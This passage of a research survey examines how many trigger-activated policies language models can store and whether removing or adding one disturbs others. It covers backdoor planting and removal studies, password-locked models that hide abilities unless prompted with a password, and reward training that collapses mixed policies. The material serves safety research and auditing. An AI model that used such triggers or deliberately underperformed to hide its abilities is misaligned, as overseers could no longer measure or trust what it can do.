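| A plausible token after an English key | Nasery and colleagues | 24,576 | No significant damage |
| The same string for every key | *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* | 10 | Not raised further |
| One of 100 strings | Maloyan and colleagues | 1,000 | K was fixed |
| A wrong label | Sivapiromrat and colleagues | 3 | Success barely changed |
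| A preset picture or a style | Jiang and colleagues | 10 | Slight decline |

### Whole policies

The 24,576 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B would be enough to imitate 24 policies with 1,024 memorised replies each, but memorised replies don't help with new questions. The main source of conflict between policies was also absent, because no sentence needed different responses under different triggers.

In *One Policy, Infinite NPCs*, Hong (2026) came closer to counting whole policies by training one network to control many characters in a simple life-simulation game. A character might eat, work, rest or socialise, depending on its needs, the time of day and who is nearby. A separate language model converts a short description of the character's personality and job into a list of numbers. The control network, which has only 207,000 parameters, takes these numbers and the current situation as input and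 outputs the next action. The description acts as a trigger, and it selects a full policy because it affects the character's choices in every situation.

Hong combined 15 personality types with 20 occupations to make 300 character descriptions, and trained the network on 240 of them. The other 60 used four occupations left out of training. To test whether these 60 characters behaved distinctly, Hong used a classifier to match each character's behavior to its description. The classifier picked the right description out of the 60 between 17% and 28% of the time, depending on the network's design, compared with 1.7% for guessing.

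The classifier was therefore usually wrong, but the network may still have kept the policies separate. A shy chef and a shy professor may reasonably spend their days in similar ways. The test characters were also new to the network, so their scores measure how well it generalises, not how well it keeps trained policies apart.

In a version with 500 descriptions, the classifier had to choose among 100 new characters and was right 2.3% of the time, against 1% for guessing. For this version, Hong had also made the map four times as large, increased the number of characters on it from 4 to 16, and cut training from 300 rounds to 200. Any of these changes could have caused the drop in accuracy, so the two results don't show that the network reached its capacity somewhere between 300 and 500 personas.

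Another experiment tested ten personas, all seen in training, in three games with different rules. A classifier identified the right persona 56% to 69% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. This is the closest the study comes to a fidelity score. The remaining 31% to 44% is an upper estimate of crosstalk, because it includes the classifier's own mistakes.

Hong attributes the separation to a term in the training objective that rewards behaviour that identifies the persona. Without this term, identification fell to about chance in every game, although the networks were the same size. In one version of the life simulation, the characters scored more points without it, so a developer who looked only at the game score would have missed the problem.

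This evidence for the training view may be weaker than it looks, because in the three games with ten personas, the term Hong removed also trained the program that identified the persona. The program may have failed mainly because it lacked that training, rather than because the policies were less distinct. When Hong ran the life-simulation networks in a commercial game engine, the personas' patterns of activity differed slightly more without the term than with it. The term may have made the personas easier for that program to recognise without making them more distinct overall.

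The number of descriptions also does not equal the number of policies stored in the weights. A description of a hard-working, sociable chef already contains much of the information needed to act like one. The network can learn a general rule for turning descriptions into behaviour and apply it to characters it has never seen, much as a CTRL model accepts invented web addresses. An arbitrary password contains no such information, so the weights would have to store which policy goes with each password. Replacing Hong's descriptions with random codes would test this, since the network could not infer a character's behaviour from its trigger.

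None of these studies increased the number of full policies, K, at several model sizes while measuring crosstalk. Nasery and colleagues varied both the number of triggers and the size of the model, but each trigger produced a fixed response. Hong trained full policies, but changed the game and the number of policies together, and did not compare networks of different sizes.

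## Does changing one stored policy leave the others alone?

A network can score perfectly on every trigger and still hold policies that depend on one another. The scores are measured with the weights fixed, so they show what each trigger produces but not which parts of the network produce it. Suppose a single mechanism detects unusual phrases and activates the behaviour paired with each. Every trigger would work, and leakage and crosstalk could both be zero, but damage to that mechanism would disable all the policies.

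A stronger test is to remove one policy with further training and then measure all of them again. With eight policies, the results form a new table with a row for each policy removed and a column for each policy tested. If the policies are independent, success falls to zero on the diagonal and stays the same everywhere else. Any further training can make a network forget things, as happened to some of the fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B, so the test also needs a control, which is a copy of the network trained for just as long on text without triggers.

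A network can fail this test without crosstalk. It might never confuse French with German and still lose both when someone removes one. This does harm only if the developer changes the weights again, for example to correct one policy out of fifty.

The four views also predict different effects of removing a policy. If storage is the limit, removal frees space, so the other policies should stay the same or improve. If interference is the limit, removal also eliminates the noise that policy added, although the new training may disturb unrelated policies that share neurons with it. On the shared-machinery view, similar policies should fail together. On the training view, the outcome depends on whether the new examples train the network to keep the other policies.

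### Removing one of eight backdoors

In June 2026 Bouger and colleagues ran this test on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families. Each of the eight triggers was a sequence of three rare words, and the behaviours they triggered were two languages, two tones, two fixed sentences and two letter cases. The Qwen and Llama models learned all eight in a short extra round of pretraining, with each trigger in 1% of the examples. The Gaperon models already had language triggers from their original pretraining and learned only the other six this way.

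Only the 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned all eight triggers well. The three smaller models had seven weakly learned triggers in total, and the three larger models had two. All six models trained for the same number of steps, so the larger ones may have done better because they can hold more policies or because they learn faster.

To remove a policy, the researchers trained the model for 20 more steps on ordinary text. They inserted that policy's trigger into 1% of the examples and let the original text continue after it, giving about 200 examples in which the trigger had no effect. They did this separately for each trigger, starting each time from the model with all its backdoors, and trained a control copy on text with no triggers.

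In the larger Llama model, removing the German policy or the letter-case policies also suppressed the French policy. Removing the "MY NAME IS BOB" policy left French nearly unchanged. Most effects between policies ran in both directions. The policies kept working in the control copy, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the losses. General damage doesn't either, because every copy scored within 1.2 points of the control on three standard tests.

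The fixed sentences were the exception in all six models. In the larger Llama model, they still appeared almost every time after any other kind of policy was removed, but removing a fixed sentence weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed sentences rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. It's also possible that a fixed sentence is so easy to learn that the model produces it with a margin too large for a side effect of other training to overcome.

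The larger Gaperon model gave a similar result even though it had learned its policies at different stages. Removing either language trigger also removed the other and weakened the lower-case policy. Removing the lower-case policy weakened both language triggers. The link between the language triggers and the lower-case policy therefore doesn't depend on a model learning them together.

Lack of space is a poor explanation for any of these effects, since eight simple behaviours take up a negligible part of a model with billions of parameters. Chance overlap between neurons is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it should link different pairs of policies in different models. Shared machinery is a better explanation, at least for French and German, but it doesn't easily explain why the two fixed sentences, which look like the most similar pair, did not affect each other equally.

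### Comparing the changes inside the network

To find out why some removals spread, Bouger and colleagues compared the changes that different removals made inside the network. Take a set of prompts that all end with the French trigger. For each component ℓ of the network (an attention head or a block of neurons), they measured how far its output on these prompts had moved after a removal, and averaged over the prompts. This gives a list of shifts, d(ℓ), for each removal. The Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) between the removal of another policy b′ and the removal of French is the sum over all components of the differences between their shifts:

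CASD = Σ | d_b′(ℓ) − d_French(ℓ) |

Here is an invented example with three components:

| Component | French removed | German removed | Fixed sentence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Attention head 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Block of neurons | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| CASD from the French removal | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Before any removal training, all the shifts are zero, so the distance starts at 0.9. Removing German changes the network's response to the French trigger in nearly the same way as removing French does. Removing the fixed sentence hardly changes that response.

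In the larger Llama model, every removal that suppressed French ended with a distance below about 300. French kept working until the distance neared that level, then failed quickly. The rank correlation between the distance and the remaining success rate, where 1 means they always rise and fall together, was 0.875 to 0.945 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models.

These correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Many of the data points are successive steps of the same training run, during which the distance and the success rate both tend to fall. Any training that stops French from appearing also makes the network continue in English, so its later components should behave much as they do after the French removal. The measure also compares only the size of each shift, so two removals could push a component in opposite directions and still count as identical.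 Bouger and colleagues call the measure a proxy. For the larger Qwen model, the correlation dropped from 0.904 to 0.725 when they measured the shifts differently.

Because the failure is sudden, a policy can keep its full success rate while training on another policy brings it close to collapse. A test of independence that removed only one policy and measured only success rates would miss this, but removing several in a row might reveal it.

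### Shared behaviours or a shared habit of heeding triggers?

Removing the German policy could suppress the French one in two ways. The two policies may share parts of the network that produce the behaviour. Or the network may have learned to behave normally after any odd sequence of three words, in which case the behaviours could be entirely separate and only the tendency to respond to triggers would be shared. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the shared form of their triggers could explain part of the effect.

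A shared habit is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the fixed sentences had the same kind of trigger and survived. Another experiment counts against it too. In the larger Llama model, the researchers replaced the trigger for a positive tone with ten owl emojis. Removing the owl-triggered policy noticeably affected French, though ten owls look nothing like three rare words. Removing French had little effect on the owl-triggered policy. A broader habit of responding to anything out of place could still explain this result. Bouger and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to their choice of policies, and they didn't try the owl trigger with letter case, which has a stronger link to French.

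Policies could also share the steps between recognising the trigger and producing the behaviour. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* argues that for every trigger of this kind, the network has to detect a sequence, carry a signal through its middle layers and redirect the output at the end. In the larger Gaperon model, the signal from the French trigger stayed separate from ordinary French until the last layer. Removal training could therefore block the signal without harming the model's French. If signals from several triggers take the same route, blocking one could block them all. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that the attention heads used by the language triggers overlap with those that normally control the output language, so the French and German triggers may share a route there. Neither study traced triggers for tone or letter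 case.

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the trigger's form and the behaviour independently. Suppose one model has a three-word trigger for French, a three-word trigger for a positive tone and an emoji trigger for German. If removing the French policy mainly suppresses German, the behaviours or the routes to them are shared. If it mainly suppresses the positive tone, the network has learned to ignore triggers of that form. Retraining the lost policies would also help. If French came back after far fewer examples than it first took to learn, the removal had disconnected it without erasing it.

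The effect on other policies also depends on how the policy is removed. It grew when Bouger and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, and when they put the trigger in a larger share of the examples. None of the removal data showed the other seven triggers working, so the training did not reward the network for preserving them. If adding a few such examples kept the other policies intact, that would support the training view. It would also mean that a developer could edit one policy safely, but only by also training on examples of all the others.

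### Adding a backdoor can overwrite an old one

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, used a similar effect to remove backdoors when the defender doesn't know their triggers. They planted two known triggers in a model that already had a backdoor, then trained the model to respond normally to those two.

In Lin and colleagues' main example, the old trigger made a Qwen model begin its answers with "Aha", and the new triggers made it reply "What can I say". After the new triggers were planted, the old one tended to produce the new reply. This is crosstalk in the strict sense, caused by adding a policy. The overwriting was incomplete, so to strengthen it they added a term to the training objective that pulled together the network's final-layer values for the two new triggers.

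The table shows how often the old backdoors still worked, averaged over three kinds of trigger. The baseline is further training on clean examples alone.

| Model | Before | After clean examples alone | After planting and removing known triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% |

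Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. Lin and colleagues also plotted the network's internal values and found that the old and new triggers formed neighbouring clusters in the final layer. This is weak evidence of shared storage, because triggers that lead to the same reply should produce similar values just before the output. The triggers formed no such simple pattern in a middle layer.

The old "Aha" backdoor was easily disrupted even though its response was nearly fixed, while the fixed sentences in Bouger and colleagues' models were not. The order of training may be the reason. Bouger and colleagues trained their Llama and Qwen models on all eight triggers in the same round, each with its own behaviour, so the models had to learn to distinguish them. Lin and colleagues' models learned the new triggers later, from data that contained no examples of the old one, so nothing in that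 data kept the network from treating the old trigger as another version of the new ones.

If so, a capacity experiment has to retest every earlier policy after each addition, or train all of them together.

### Unlocking one ability unlocks others

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, 2024) found that separate passwords didn't keep abilities separate either. They fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They did this to see whether an auditor without the password could recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning.

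In one version, each domain had its own password. For instance, the algebra password unlocked good answers only in algebra. If a prompt contained another domain's password, the model had to imitate the weak model, so training explicitly taught it to tell the passwords apart.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 512 good answers from a single domain, with no password in the prompts. The table gives approximate accuracy without a password, averaged over domains.

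| Locked domains | Number of passwords | Before | After 512 answers from one domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, by topic | 3 | 3% | 44–46% |
| Mathematics, by difficulty | 4 | 31% | 48–50% |
| Multiple-choice questions, by subject | 4 | 39% | 56–58% |
| Programming and mathematics | 2 | 5% | 25–30% |

Fine-tuning on one domain also improved performance in the others. Greenblatt and colleagues found that the improvement in those other domains was roughly as strong with separate passwords as with a single one, and usually close to what they got from 512 answers drawn from all the domains. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk about the same project, Krasheninnikov (2024) reported that eight good answers recovered most of the hidden performance when one password covered all of mathematics.

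The locked policies shared more than a typical set of policies would, so this may be weaker evidence against their independence than it looks. Every password made the network answer as well as it could, and without a password it imitated a weak model in every domain. Fine-tuning without a password changes that default. If the network had learned one general rule to answer badly unless the right password was present, weakening that rule in algebra would improve its geometry answers as well, even if it recognised each password separately.

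Another experiment suggests that the rule was general. When Greenblatt and colleagues left one subject out of the locking, the model still answered badly in that subject without the password. Their explanation is that the general idea of a correct answer is more salient to the model than the idea of a correct biology answer. A better test of independence would change what one password does, for example by training the model to answer in French after the algebra password, and then check whether its replies to the other passwords change.

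Storage can't explain the unlocking, because the model kept the hidden abilities throughout and 512 examples were enough to bring them out. The result fits the shared-machinery view, with the default behaviour as the shared part. It also shows a limit of the training view, since contrast examples taught these models to respond differently to each password but did not stop later training from weakening that separation.

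Using separate passwords for difficulty levels also caused leakage before anyone tried to unlock the models. With a single password, accuracy on mathematics without it was about 4%. This rose to 31% with four passwords for four difficulty levels, but was 3% with three passwords for three topics. Algebra problems are easy to distinguish from geometry problems, but level 3 problems are much harder to distinguish from level 4 problems. The leakage therefore depended mainly on how easily the model could distinguish the domains, and very little on the number of passwords.

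Policies added by fine-tuning may also be easier to undo than policies learned during the original training. In a toy task with much smaller models, locks that were present from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to undo as locks added later.

### Rewarding one of two named policies

A policy can also disappear from a model's replies because training has made the model choose a different one. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues showed this in July 2026 in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, on multiple-choice science questions, each preceded by the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B".

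Half the training replies came from each of two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. Each reply begins with the character's name, which shows which policy the model is using. After this training, the model replied as Alice about half the time and as Bob the rest, under either label. Its accuracy was about 0.40 under each label.

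The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only. They rewarded correct answers and ignored the name.

| | Before the reward training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replies as Alice | about 50% | nearly 100% |
| Accuracy under label A | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy under label B | 0.40 | 0 |

The questions were the same under both labels. When label B was rewarded instead, Bob took over and accuracy under label A fell to zero. Training on either label therefore destroyed performance on the other.

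Barzdukas and colleagues describe the model as a mixture of policies:

π(y|x) = w₁π₁(y|x) + w₂π₂(y|x) + … + w_Kπ_K(y|x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, and π₁(y|x) is the probability that the first policy gives that reply. The mixture weights w add up to 1 and are separate from the network's own weights. Because they don't depend on x, the model behaves as if it picked Alice or Bob at random before the label had any effect, so training that favours Alice under label A also favours her under label B, where she refuses.

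To see how rewards change the mixture, they treat the policies as fixed and let training adjust only the mixture weights. Each weight w_i is proportional to e^(η_i), where η_i is a number that training can change. If r_i is policy i's average reward and R is the average over the whole mixture, then gradient ascent, which moves each η in the direction that raises R, gives

rate of change of η_i = w_i (r_i − R)

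Suppose Alice earns 0.65 under label A and Bob earns nothing. With equal weights, R is 0.325, so Alice's η rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.325, or about 0.16, and Bob's falls at the same rate. Alice's η keeps rising and Bob's keeps falling as long as Bob has any weight left. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy earning less than the best one shrinks towards zero. If several policies tie for best, any initial differences between their weights grow.

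The formula predicts a starting accuracy of about 0.33, half of 0.65, but the experiment found 0.40. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute the gap to their test, which always took the model's most likely reply and so exaggerated small imbalances in the mixture. When they sampled replies at random instead, accuracy under label A doubled from 0.30 to 0.60, roughly as the formula predicts.

### Why this is a change of selection

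The model still answered the science questions under label A, with accuracy close to the 65.1% that the original model scored before any of this training. This is evidence that it kept the ability to answer them, but not that Bob's policy, answering under B and refusing under A, was still in the weights.

A version with years as labels gives better evidence. Its three policies were to answer questions dated up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse any later ones. They made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the training examples, and at first the model used the 2024 policy 78% of the time. After training with rewards on questions from 2025, it used the 2025 policy 81% of the time. After further training with rewards on questions from 2026, it used the 2026 policy 96% of the time. The 2026 policy, which began as 5% of the mixture, had therefore survived a round of training that mainly favoured the 2025 policy.

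The middle step also matches the mathematics. The 2025 and 2026 policies both answer questions from 2025, so they earned equal rewards. The 2025 policy started with three times as many examples, and its lead grew. All three policies refuse questions from 2027, and accuracy on those stayed at zero.

Barzdukas and colleagues also built a version with six labels and 20 component policies, one for each way to choose three labels from six. Each policy answered under its three labels and refused under the others. The researchers rewarded answers under A, D and F. Only one policy answers under all three, and the model came to use it almost every time. Accuracy rose to roughly 60% under those labels and fell to zero under B, C and E.

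The count of 20 policies overstates what this model had to store, for the same reason as with the character descriptions in Hong's game. Each policy's name listed the labels it answered, as in "I am ADF", so a single rule produces all 20: answer if the label appears in the name, and refuse otherwise.

The effect didn't depend on refusals or artificial labels. When the characters gave wrong answers instead of refusing, accuracy under label B fell from 40% to 15%. Another version required the model to tell science questions from reading-comprehension questions by their content. Rewarding correct answers on reading comprehension raised accuracy on those questions from 17.2% to 34.3% and cut accuracy on science from 36.5% to zero. In a larger model, with 27 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 91.8% under the rewarded label and fell from 44.3% to zero under the other.

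This is a problem for any attempt to measure capacity from replies alone. After the reward training, a score table would show one policy where there had been two or 20, although the network had not run out of room. The loss occurred because all the labels shared one choice between policies, so training that rewarded one label changed the choice for all of them, and not because the policies interfered with each other.

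Networks with ordinary triggers should be less fragile, because the trigger is supposed to determine which policy has most of the weight. In the formula, each w would become w(x), close to 1 when that policy's trigger is present and close to 0 otherwise. Training on one trigger could then leave the other policies' weights unchanged, but only if the network computes each weight separately. If it uses shared parts to decide which policy applies, changing the decision for one trigger can change it for others, which may be what happened to the French and German backdoors.

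Researchers could test more directly whether Bob's policy survives the reward training by starting the model's reply with "I am Bob" and checking whether it then answers correctly under label B. Barzdukas and colleagues did this after the first stage of training, and it worked as intended, but after the second stage they report only replies that the model began by itself.
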